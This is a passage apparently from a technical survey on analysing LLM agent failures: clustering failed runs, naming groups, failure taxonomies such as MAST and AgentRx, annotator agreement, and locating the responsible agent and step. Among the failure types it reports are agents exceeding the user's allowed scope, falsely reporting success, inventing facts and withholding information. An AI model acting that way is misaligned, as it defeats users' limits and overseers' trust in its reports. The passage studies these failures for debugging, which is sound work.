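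Suppose that no other failure has a similarity above 0.40 with any of the four. Their average similarity is 0.35, which is below 0.40, so the group fails the test. Removing the link between C and D leaves D alone. A, B and C now average 0.49, but they also fail because C has a similarity of 0.60 with D, which is now outside the group. Removing the link between B and C leaves A and B together. This pair passes because their similarity is 0.66, higher than the 0.61 between B and C. The final groups are A with B, C alone and D alone. This is correct because reading every result page would fix A and B but not C or D.

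In an experiment with 961 failures and a margin of 0.05, removing the constraint reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which contained 650 failures. On a similar set of 940 failures, the judge marked 2,711 pairs as the same, an average of 5.8 links per failure, not counting automatic matches. In a network with random links, a large connected group starts to form once points average about one link each. Links between similar failures are not random, but a few stray links are enough to join separate groups.

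The constraint can also split failures that belong together. It compares the average similarity within a group to the highest similarity with any failure outside it, so one very similar failure outside the group is enough to break it up. Two failures can form a pair only if each is the other's nearest neighbour by at least the margin. Huang and colleagues found 565 groups among the 1,244 failures. Of these, 361 contain a single failure, and the largest contains 15. Some of the single failures may be rare weaknesses, while others may belong in larger groups.

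Standard clustering algorithms can replace the network. *The Collaboration Tax* uses *k-means*, which places a fixed number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. The user has to choose the number of groups in advance, but a tester wants to find that number. When Herter and colleagues had software choose it by a quality score, k-means split the crashes from one program's only bug into 20 groups and put the crashes from another program's six bugs into two groups.

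GPTrace uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It still needs a distance threshold, so GPTrace tries several and, among the clusterings that score well, picks the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues reason that a bug hidden in a large group is likely to appear again after programmers fix the other bugs in that group. This makes sense for debugging, but it biases the count of distinct bugs downwards.

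### Naming the groups

An LLM can name a group after reading a few of its members, but the name may be too vague to be useful. *The Collaboration Tax* bans generic words such as "verification", "communicate" and "format" from group names, because otherwise the LLM could call every coordination failure a lack of verification. The rule produces names like "moved_without_confirming_layout", which describe something an engineer can look for in a trajectory.

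To name each group, Huang and colleagues have the LLM write a one-sentence description of it. The judge then tests the description on every member and on the 15 most similar failures outside the group. It must fit all the members and none of the outsiders. One accepted description covers eight failures in which the agent handed a customer to a human and then skipped the required closing actions.

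Of the 565 groups, 536 have a description that passed this test and 29 do not. At least 334 of the 536 contain only one failure. Their descriptions may be accurate for that one incident, but no second failure shares the pattern.

*ProbeLLM* (2026), which several of the same researchers built earlier for models that answer questions, pairs failures at the edge of a group with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. These pairs help the LLM describe where the weakness stops, whereas a comparison with other failures shows only how it differs from other weaknesses.

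### How accurate the groups are

To test their groups, Huang and colleagues withheld every fourth failure before grouping the rest. An LLM then read the descriptions and assigned each withheld failure to a group or to none. The judge compared each assigned failure with one member of its group and confirmed 88.5% of the assignments on the 1,244-failure corpus.

The percentage measures agreement with a model judge, not with known causes. GPT-5.6 Sol explained the failures, judged the pairs, wrote the descriptions, and made and confirmed the assignments, so any mistake it makes consistently counts as agreement. The percentage also omits failures that the LLM assigned to no group, so a procedure could score well by leaving out difficult cases.

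The same measure shows which parts of the method matter. The table covers variants on the 961 failures, again with a margin of 0.05.

| Variant | Pairs sent to the judge | Groups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 15 neighbours | 7,449 | 505 | 91.8% |
| 5 neighbours | 2,614 | 506 | 93.3% |
| 30 neighbours | 14,297 | 505 | 92.4% |
| One threshold, no judged pairs | 0 | 500 | 92.1% |
| No density constraint | 7,449 | 23 | 78.0% |

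Judging the pairs made no clear difference. A single similarity threshold produced almost the same number of groups and slightly higher agreement, even though a score based on the judge's own verdicts should have favoured groups that the judge helped to build. The density constraint, which is only arithmetic, raised the result of a repeat evaluation from 70.7% to 91.4%. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend it on good explanations and apply the constraint before paying for thousands of judgments.

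Huang and colleagues also asked two people to check 30 withheld failures. The annotators saw each failure once with its assigned description and once with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. One accepted 28 of the assigned descriptions and the other 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%. With 30 failures, the true rejection rate could plausibly be between about 66% and 93%.

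The acceptances show that the descriptions usually fit, but the five alternatives that each annotator did not reject matter more for counting weaknesses. Annotators may have been undecided about some of them, since they could answer that they had too little information. If the others fit, two groups describe the same error and the count of 565 is too high.

If the same groups recur in related agents, that would be another sign that the groups capture real weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found at least one shared group in 4 of the 9 pairs of configurations that differed only in model version or harness, and in 26 of the 181 other pairs. This is weak evidence, because the related pairs started from the same four tasks, which may explain some of the overlap.

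### Step clusters and text patterns

Grouping individual steps, without asking a model to explain any run, takes less compute. Dar's system, Taxi, computes an embedding for every step in a company's logs, groups the steps with k-means, and has an LLM name each group from a small sample. Comparing every pair of the 87,140 steps in the code-scanner runs would take 3.8 billion comparisons. K-means with 30 groups needs only 2.6 million per round, and each is simple arithmetic.

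Taxi also lets users search the text of all steps for patterns such as tool names and error messages. In the code-scanner runs, all four models misjudged the same 574 of 2,737 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. A search of the file paths showed that 265 of the 574 came from a single code repository. The benchmark labels 5% of this repository's warnings as real vulnerabilities, while the models called 58% of them real, and Dar found that the code the models cited looked exploitable. Faulty labels in this repository may therefore account for almost half of the shared failures.

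Dar describes five problems that the step groups revealed in production:

| Problem | What the group contained | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broken search | Searches that returned nothing | A tool silently treated valid search patterns as having no matches |
| Scope violation | Steps outside the task's stated limits | The agent investigated more than the user had allowed |
| Repeated lookup | The same infrastructure fact, worked out again in every run | The agent did not treat an unchanging fact as known |
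| Missing program | Attempts to use a tool, followed by giving up | Nobody had installed the tool in the test environment |
| Expired credential | Nearly identical login failures | Someone had revoked an access token |

Grouping only the failed runs would have missed much of the problem in these cases, because agents with the broken search often still completed their tasks and none of the runs with the repeated lookup failed. The expired credential is the easiest kind of failure to group because it left almost the same text in many unrelated runs.

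The cases are anecdotes from the company that built the system. Dar does not report how many groups revealed no real problem or how many known problems the method missed, so the cases do not show how accurate the method is.

Step groups also miss omissions, because an agent that never saves the required report leaves no step that shows the error. Even when a step does show the error, the groups may reflect the subject of the work rather than the agent's behaviour. When Dar clustered the code-scanner steps by embedding, the groups reflected what the code was about, such as database queries or redirects. Groups based on text patterns reflected what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error.

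Patterns fail when the meaning depends on the whole sentence. For example, a pattern meant to find claims that an input is safe will also match a sentence explaining why a safety measure is insufficient. Dar is testing small models here that answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. One of them scored 11,760 steps for mistakes in under five minutes. The system then built 28 categories from the 594 highest-scoring steps, including one for agents that treat a failed search as confirmation of a vulnerability. Dar describes this part of Taxi as experimental.

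### Tools in which a model reads every run

According to Dar, whose company has built a competing system, Laminar and Docent, from the research lab Transluce, have an LLM look for problems in the runs and cluster only its findings. An LLM that reads a whole run can notice a missing step or an error that emerges over several steps, which clustering individual steps cannot do. But it may describe the same error differently in two runs, so clustering its findings involves the same choices about similarity and chains as any other grouping.

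Dar's main objection is the cost at production volumes, which leads teams to read only a sample. A sample can miss a rare weakness. If 20 out of 10,000 runs share one, a random 5% sample has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Combining the methods reduces the work. Text patterns can first separate the failures that have a uniform error message, such as the expired credential, and a tester needs to read only one or two of those. An LLM can then explain each remaining failure, and a procedure with a density constraint can group the explanations.

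## Failure taxonomies and how well people agree on them

A group of failures is meaningful only within the set of failures used to form it, because adding new failures changes the similarity thresholds and some of the groups. Groups also rarely span agents. Only 27 of the 565 that Huang and colleagues found contained failures from more than one agent configuration. A *taxonomy* is a list of failure categories with fixed names and definitions. A team that labels failures with one can check whether its agent falsely reports success less often after an update, or compare its agent with another company's.

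The categories in a failure taxonomy may be so broad that one label covers dozens of weaknesses. Two annotators may also give the same failure different labels.

### How researchers build one

Most taxonomies come from a procedure with four parts:

1. *Open coding.* Annotators read trajectories without any list and write a short note on each error.
2. *Merging.* They combine notes that describe the same behaviour, and stop when further trajectories add no new categories.
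3. *Agreement rounds.* Several annotators separately label the same few trajectories, compare their labels, and rewrite the definitions that they applied differently.
4. *Automatic labelling.* A judge labels the remaining trajectories with the finished definitions, and the researchers compare its labels with human ones on a sample.

In the refund example, an annotator might write "read only the first page" for run 4 and "refunded five of seven items" for run 3. Merging could turn both notes into "acted on an incomplete result list".

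Researchers adapt the procedure to their data. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people or companies, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. These agents cannot see each other's files, so an annotator who reads only their messages cannot tell whether a claim is true. The researchers checked the most important labels against logs of what each agent's environment contained. In one case, a legal agent reported that nobody had provided an expert report, but another agent had the report and the legal agent had never asked for it.

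Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used a language model for most of the reading. It summarised 3,211 failed debates between agents and proposed three to eight tags for each. A program merged tags with nearly the same wording, and the researchers removed redundant categories by hand. Any category with more than 600 entries was split.

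### What kappa measures

Two annotators can agree often by chance, especially on a rare category, because both will mark it absent most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label.

Suppose two people check 100 failed runs for "the agent did not verify its result". Each marks 20 runs, and they have 12 in common. They agree on 84% of the runs: the 12 that both marked and the 72 that neither marked. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Despite the 84% agreement, each person confirms only 12 of the other's 20 marks.

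Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Some studies instead report Jaccard agreement, which is the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number at least one chose. Jaccard agreement is 12/28, or 0.43, in the example, and it does not correct for chance.

### MAST, the 2025 starting point

Later taxonomies are usually defined by comparison with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* for systems in which several agents share one task, for example by playing different roles in a software company. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. A run can have several modes, so the shares below are of all labels assigned rather than of runs.

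| Category | Failure mode | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobey task specification | Ignores a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | Acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Repeats work already done | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
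| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | Restarts the exchange without reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | Proceeds despite ambiguity | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | Does not pass on what others need | 0.8% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | Disregards a colleague's message | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
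| Task verification | Premature termination | Stops before finishing | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Skips some or all checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Checks, but approves a wrong result | 9.1% |

Three annotators labelled traces in rounds, and the list shrank from 18 failure modes to 17 and then to 14. They reached a high kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces, but they had worked through earlier versions of the definitions. Newcomers with only the written list would probably agree less.

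Cemri, Pan and colleagues then used OpenAI's o1 model as a judge to label traces. Compared with the human labels, it reached 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, which happens when the average failure mode applies to about 15% of traces. A judge that never found any failure would then be right 85% of the time. If the 94% counts each yes-or-no decision separately, the judge makes a little under one wrong decision per trace (6% of 14 decisions), while a trace has only about two true labels. They also report a kappa of 0.79, which they attribute to the judge in the introduction and to human annotators in a later section.

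The kappa of 0.88 is mostly evidence about agreement on the common modes, because the 15 traces would contain few examples of the rare ones. At two labels per trace, they would contain about 30 labels, and each of the five modes with a share below 3% would appear less than once on average.

The judge labelled all 1,642 traces in the published collection, which come from seven frameworks and eight benchmarks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama. The shares in the table therefore describe agents from 2025 or earlier, and the distribution may be different for newer models.

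MAST's definitions of failure types have held up better than the share of failures it reported for each type. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to agents using three newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones.

 

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that the label "incorrect verification" applied to 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The label is more common in failed runs for all three models, and it allows a comparison between them that no set of groups would. But it is almost useless for sorting GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs, because it applies to nearly all of them.

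### Newer fixed lists

MAST has no category for a failure outside the agents, such as a broken connection. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a debugging tool with nine failure categories, several of which cover such failures. The researchers derived the nine categories from 115 failed runs of customer-service, incident-management and web agents, using grounded theory, the method behind open coding. The last column of the table sorts the eight invented refund runs into these categories.

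| AgentRx category | Meaning | Refund runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence failure | Skipped required steps or added unplanned ones | |
| Invention of new information | Stated or altered facts without support in the trace | 8 |
| Invalid invocation | Called a tool with malformed or missing arguments | |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | Misread a result and acted on it | 1–5 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstood the goal and planned wrongly | |
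| Under-specified user intent | Lacked information needed to proceed | |
| Intent not supported | Had no tool for the request | |
| Guardrails triggered | Safety or access rules blocked the run | |
| System failure | A connection or tool failed | 6, 7 |

The four fixes fall under only three categories, because "misinterpretation of tool output" covers both the outdated policy page and the shortened result list. The sorting is also debatable. If the shop's instructions required a check of the policy date, runs 1 and 2 could count as plan adherence failures. Someone who thinks the timeout matters more than the false report would put run 8 under system failure. Microsoft gives no figure for how often its annotators agreed on such cases. AgentRx assigns each run one category, for the first error the run could not recover from, whereas MAST allows several.

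Other lists from 2026 are longer. Who&When Pro, a benchmark for failure attribution, has 18 error modes. Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 in more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Some of their modes are missing from MAST because MAST assumes that the agents work for the same side. One example is an agent that hands off a task but leaves out its client's price ceiling. Another is a lead agent that files the final document while colleagues are still preparing answers to its questions.

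### Taxonomies induced from one system's failures

A fixed list of failure types cannot cover errors that depend on one system's roles or subject matter. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a program that writes a new list for each system from that system's trajectories. Several of MAST's creators also worked on AdaMAST.

AdaMAST predefines only three broad types of failure, based on where an engineer would intervene. System-level failures require a change to the harness, role-specific failures a change to one agent's role, and domain-specific failures more subject knowledge. A language model proposes the categories within each type, and further passes remove duplicates and categories without evidence. Four LLM annotators then label five trajectories that the program had set aside. If their average kappa on broad failure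 areas is below 0.75, the program merges, adds or renames categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The number of categories in a list can grow with the number of trajectories examined, so it is not a count of weaknesses. For one system that solves maths problems, five trajectories produced 13 categories and 40 produced 21. Across 203 lists, the final size ranged from 6 to 54, with a median of 20. The lists also differ greatly between domains, and on average two of them shared only 14% of their combined categories.

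On 223 runs of software-repair agents, replacing failure descriptions with category codes shortened them about 18-fold when the taxonomy's text was spread over all the runs. The median reduction for a single run was 9-fold. The typical run had 5 of the 30 codes, and 89% of runs had a combination that no other run shared. The codes therefore preserve most differences between runs, but a tester who treated each combination as one weakness would count about 200 weaknesses in the 223 runs.

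### Do the induced categories match expert judgment?

To check the induced categories against human judgment, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues used TRAIL, 117 trajectories that four software engineers had labelled with a hand-written list of 20 categories. A panel of four language models labelled the same trajectories twice, once with TRAIL's list and once with the induced one. The induced list matched the engineers' labels better, with a kappa of 0.682 compared with 0.516.

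Both figures measure agreement on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system) rather than individual categories. For the 0.682, an area counted as present if at least one of the four models marked it. The induced list's kappa fell to 0.500 when two models had to agree and to 0.307 when three did. A stricter procedure, in which the models cited evidence and discussed their labels, raised it to 0.725 with two votes. On TRAIL's 20 individual categories, agreement with the engineers was only about 0.34.

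The language models agreed with each other much more than with the engineers. After their discussion, every pair of models reached a kappa of at least 0.587 on the 20 categories, while no model exceeded 0.334 against the engineers' labels. AdaMAST accepts a taxonomy when language models apply it consistently, and Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge that this consistency does not show that the categories are correct.

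### Do they help an agent more than a fixed list?

To test whether better failure categories lead to better repairs, the researchers ran a GPT-5 agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software-repair tasks. The agent paused at three points to check its own work, using free-text reflection, MAST or the induced list.

| Feedback | Tasks solved | Share | Lowest possible p-value against the induced list |
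|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50% | 0.002 |
| Free-text reflection | 30 | 60% | 0.06 |
| MAST | 34 | 68% | 1 |
| Induced list | 35 | 70% | |

The last column is calculated from these counts. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of feedback were equally good. Because all versions attempted the same tasks, the p-value depends only on tasks that one version solved and the other failed. The lowest p-value assumes that every such task favoured the induced list.

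Even then, the 10-point lead over free-text reflection is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the lead over MAST is a single task. The gain over no feedback is probably real, since it would be significant unless the agent without feedback solved six or more tasks that the agent with the induced list failed. Each version also attempted every task only once, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

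A second test ran all 50 tasks three times in Claude Code, a different harness. The agent solved 64.0% without feedback, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with the induced list. It did better with the induced list than without feedback in all three runs, but it solved only 5 more of the 150 attempts than it did with MAST.

A third experiment used the categories to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each task. For one agent, selection with the matching list picked a successful attempt for 73.0% of tasks. Selection with a list induced from mathematics olympiad problems did as well, at 74.2%, and selection with MAST reached 68.5%. The selection program also used general features such as error counts, which probably account for much of its accuracy. Higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the categories describe an agent's actual weaknesses.

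### How much a broad category hides

Huang and colleagues also compared their groups with eight fixed categories. The "incomplete" category contained 264 of the 961 failures, and those 264 fell into 163 different groups. Their method probably splits some weaknesses across several groups, so 163 is likely too high a count of the weaknesses in that category. But even if it overcounted tenfold, "incomplete" would still cover about 16.

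Broad labels are common in other taxonomies too. Pitre and colleagues found recovery or correction failures, where agents did not repair an earlier mistake, in 94.9% of failed debates. A label that broad can help a designer decide what to work on in general, but it does little to distinguish one failed debate from another.

Even a precise label can also fail to identify a cause. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, call MAST's most frequent mode, step repetition, a surface-level symptom. An agent may repeat a step because it lost its history, the tool returned an unclear result, or nobody specified when to stop. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that "incorrect verification" covered failures with five kinds of origin.

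Finally, an error that fits a category may not have caused the failure. Pitre and colleagues had debates annotated with the outcome hidden, and 91.2% of the 500 successful ones also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a mistaken view of the question after a correction, appeared in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. Labelling some successful runs as well shows which categories are more common in failures and therefore worth investigating.

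### Agreement when annotators work separately

Three more studies from 2026 show how far annotators agree on failure categories. Pitre and colleagues had three people label each of 200 failed debates. *The Collaboration Tax* had four experts judge, among other things, whether agents had exchanged complete and confirmed information, which it calls grounding. *BenchTrace* compared the failure modes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned in six kinds of task.

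| Annotators | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | MAST's 14 modes | κ 0.88 |
| o1 and people | MAST's 14 modes | κ 0.77 |
| LLM panel and four engineers | Three areas in TRAIL | κ 0.725 |
| LLM panel and four engineers | 20 categories in TRAIL | κ about 0.34 |
| Four experts | Grounding in *The Collaboration Tax* | Fleiss' κ 0.398 |
| Two LLMs | Failure modes in *BenchTrace* | κ 0.230 to 0.641 |
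| Three people | Broad categories of debate failure | Jaccard 0.82 |
| Three people | Detailed categories of debate failure | Jaccard 0.73 |

MAST's 0.88 is the highest figure, and a team with a new list is unlikely to match it. The *BenchTrace* figures are lower even though they cover only failures that both models placed at roughly the same steps and considered central. The Jaccard figures look high partly because some categories apply to almost every failed debate, so annotators often agree on them by chance.

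If two annotators each apply a label to 200 of 1,000 failed runs, a kappa of 0.88 means that they labeled about 181 of the same runs (90%). At a kappa of 0.4, they have only 104 in common (52%), even though both report 200.

Annotators tend to agree less when categories are more detailed, as the TRAIL and debate figures both show. Broad categories are easier to apply consistently, but they hide more weaknesses. Ma and colleagues had three annotators label 307 failures separately and then resolve uncertain cases and discrepancies together. Discussion probably improved the final labels, but it didn't make the categories less ambiguous, and only the agreement before discussion shows how ambiguous they are.

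### Fixed, induced or both

A fixed list of failure types suits comparisons between systems or over time, and it works even when there are few failures to analyze. The list should fit the system. MAST covers agents that share a task, AgentRx also covers failures of tools and access, and Shekkizhar and colleagues' list covers agents that represent different parties.

An induced list of failure categories is useful for repair because its categories can name a particular role or type of task, but it loses its value for comparison if it keeps changing. In one long experiment, AdaMAST revised a list from 36 categories to 16, so a drop in failures under a label could mean that the agent improved or that the label was removed. A team should keep the list fixed while it compares results, and relabel older failures after any revision.

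Using both fixed and induced categories takes little extra work if each induced category belongs to one fixed category. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues found that 28 of the 29 categories they induced for TRAIL had a clear counterpart in its hand-written list. Six of the induced categories fell under "tool output misinterpretation", including misreading an image and copying the wrong part of a text. A manager can then compare systems by broad category while an engineer works on the detailed ones.

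Any failure taxonomy needs a "none of these" option. When Pitre and colleagues' annotators described errors in their own words, before seeing the taxonomy, 6.6% of the errors fitted no detailed category. The team should also have two people separately label a sample and report kappa for each category as well as the average. If a category applies to 3% of failures, a sample must contain more than 300 failures to include ten of them, so for rare categories it makes sense to pick out likely cases and have both people check those.

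## Finding the responsible agent and step from the log

An engineer who knows a failure's category, such as "misinterpretation of tool output", knows what kind of error to look for, but a long run usually contains many errors. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked the errors in 50 failed runs. They found 381, an average of 7.6 per run, but only one in each run was responsible for the failure. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 went uncorrected without affecting any later decision.

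Failure attribution means finding the mistake that caused the run to fail. Most of the methods below need only the log of the failed run, so a team can apply them to thousands of failures. But they are often wrong, even when they use the strongest models of 2026.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

The most widely used definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It asks whether the run would have succeeded if one mistaken action had been correct. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ^(i,t) be the run that results from correcting agent i's mistake at step t, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adapted to the correction. The mistake is decisive if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, so that the first value minus the second is 1. Several mistakes in one run can pass this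 test, so the earliest one counts:

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau) - Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 1 \,\}$$

Here t\* is the decisive step, and the agent i that made the mistake there is the responsible agent.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use inevitability instead. Their decisive step is the first one after which every feasible continuation fails. In the same notation, with τ_≤t for the run up to and including step t, and ⊕ for joining a continuation τ′ to it:

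$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau_{\le t} \oplus \tau') = 1 \text{ for every feasible } \tau' \,\}$$

The responsible agent is the one that acted at the decisive step. An early mistake is not decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it.

The two definitions give different answers for this invented run, in which several agents handle a refund. The shop no longer charges a fee, so the customer should get $50.

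| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup agent | Opens the order and reads the price, $50 |
| 2 | Lookup agent | Opens last year's policy page, deducts a $10 fee and reports $40 |
| 3 | Reviewer | Approves $40 without checking the policy's date, which is its job |
| 4 | Payment agent | Pays the approved $40 and closes the case |

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive step is step 2, because reading the current policy would have led to the right refund. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it is step 3. The reviewer could still have sent the amount back after step 2, but no agent was left to check it after step 3, since the payment agent pays whatever the reviewer approves.

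The definition a team chooses can change how many weaknesses it counts. Suppose the lookup agent makes five different kinds of mistake and the reviewer lets all of them through. Sorting the failures by their earliest decisive mistake gives five groups, while sorting them by the point of no return gives one. Repairing the reviewer would stop all of these failures, but the five lookup mistakes would still cause failures wherever no reviewer checks the work. A team should therefore choose one definition before labelling anything, or record both steps.

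Both definitions are hard to apply literally. Zhang and colleagues assume that the steps after the correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". But if every later step is correct, fixing almost any early mistake produces a success, so the earliest mistake always counts as decisive, even if an agent repaired it two steps later. Their annotators avoided this by choosing the most severe mistakes, but severity is partly a matter of opinion. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead reruns the system from the corrected step, but the answer can then vary between reruns. The inevitability definition tends to place the decisive step too late. A language model could in principle notice an error at any later step, so on a strict reading the decisive step would often be the last irreversible action. In the refund run, that would be step 4 if the payment agent could also open the policy page.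 Chen and colleagues therefore consider each agent's role and attribute the failure to the agent that missed an error it was supposed to catch.

### Who&When and its three methods

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When to test whether a language model can find the responsible agent and step from a log. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic tasks for AI assistants. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, which contributed one log each, with at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents. These logs average 52 steps, and the longest has 130.

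Three experts spent 84 hours annotating the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until everyone agreed. The work was slow partly because, when an agent had searched the web, the annotators had to visit the sites to check whether the information was there.

The researchers then tested three ways of asking a judge, mainly GPT-4o, for the responsible agent and the decisive step:

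- *Whole log at once:* The judge reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step:* The judge reads the log one step at a time and decides whether the current step contains a mistake. The search stops at the first yes.
- *Binary search:* The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, and going step by step identified the decisive step most often, in 14.2%. Each figure is the average of four settings, which combine short or long logs with a judge that does or does not know the correct answer to the task. Going step by step found the decisive step in 25.5% of the short logs when the judge knew the answer and 15.3% when it did not, but in only 7.0% and 8.8% of the long logs, respectively. A random guess would find the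 step in 19.1% of the short logs, so all three methods did worse than chance on those logs when the judge did not know the answer.

The methods fail for different reasons. A judge that reads the whole log was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time on the long logs, but exactly right only about 4% of the time. A step-by-step search ends at the first false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags a sound step 10% of the time, it has a 21% chance of getting past 15 sound steps, which is roughly how many come before the decisive step in a typical long log. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice. Finding one step among 32 takes five choices, and a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all five right 33% of the time.

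On the long logs, it helped to combine two methods. The judge first read the whole log to name the responsible agent, then went through that agent's steps one by one. This found the responsible step in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for going through every step in the log. The combined method used about 149,000 tokens per log, while a single reading of the whole log uses about 17,000.

### Newer judges on the same logs

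GPT-4o's results are now mainly of historical interest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from prompting current models with Who&When logs. GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52.4% of the short logs and 35.7% of the long ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 46.0% and 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 identified the responsible agent in 66.7% of the short logs and 82.1% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs. If so, the 39.3% is 11 logs out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%.

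Qi and colleagues used all 184 logs and did not give the judge the correct answer. With their best plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 found the responsible step in 59 of the 126 short logs and 16 of the 58 long ones, or 41% overall. A judge can get part of any such score by guessing where errors usually occur, which the next section examines.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem, because size made no consistent difference among the seven open models they tested. But those models have only 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the same comparison, the commercial models found the decisive step in 43% to 52% of the short logs, and the best open model found it in 22%. Better models have clearly helped, although even the best ones miss most of the decisive steps in long logs.

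### Checking every step against rules

A judge that reads a long log has to notice an error and decide whether it mattered, all in one answer. Microsoft's AgentRx separates these tasks:

1. It converts the log into a standard format.
2. It writes checks from the tools' specifications and the organisation's policies, such as "do not delete data without user confirmation".
3. It applies each check only to the steps where the check is relevant and records every violation with the evidence for it.
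4. An LLM judge reads the violations and names the first error from which the run could not recover.

In the refund run, one check might require any policy page that an agent uses to be current, and another might require the reviewer to verify the date. The first would fail at step 2 and the second at step 3. The judge would then have to choose between those two steps instead of reading the whole log.

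Microsoft reports that AgentRx was 23.6 percentage points more accurate than prompting at locating the error in 115 failed runs, the same runs that produced its nine categories. A later comparison by Qi and colleagues is less favourable. Across seven sets of failed runs, AgentRx found the faulty step in 23.1% of cases on average, while plain prompts to seven different models found it in 20.0% to 31.3%. Customer-service runs should suit AgentRx best because their policies are written down, but it found the step in 36.3% of them, while all seven prompts found it in at least 41.5%. On coding runs that average 120 steps, AgentRx found it in 5.8%.

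TrajDebug, a competing system from Qi and colleagues, tracks whether the agent later repaired each error. It averaged 34.1%, but it did slightly worse than AgentRx on the long Who&When logs. Even when AgentRx is no more accurate than a prompt, its list of violations lets an engineer check the verdict.

### Comparing repeated runs

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted a method from ordinary debugging called *spectrum analysis*. A line of code that runs in most failing tests and few passing ones is probably faulty. Their system, FAMAS, treats agents' actions in the same way. It reruns the failed task 20 times, and an LLM turns each log into a list of entries that consist of an agent, an action and the resulting state. The LLM also merges entries that mean the same thing in different words. FAMAS then scores each action:

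$$S = \alpha \cdot K \cdot (1 + \beta)(1 + \gamma), \qquad K = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf} + n_{uf}} + \frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf} + n_{cs}}\right)$$

K, the core of the formula, uses the number of failed runs that contain the action (n_cf), failed runs without it (n_uf), and successful runs that contain it (n_cs). K equals 1 if the action occurs in every failed run and no successful one.

The other factors adjust for how agents behave. β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs that include the action. α is 1 + log_{1/λ}(f), where f is the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run and λ is 0.9. Each run in which the action occurs k times adds only λ^(k−1) to n_cf or n_cs.

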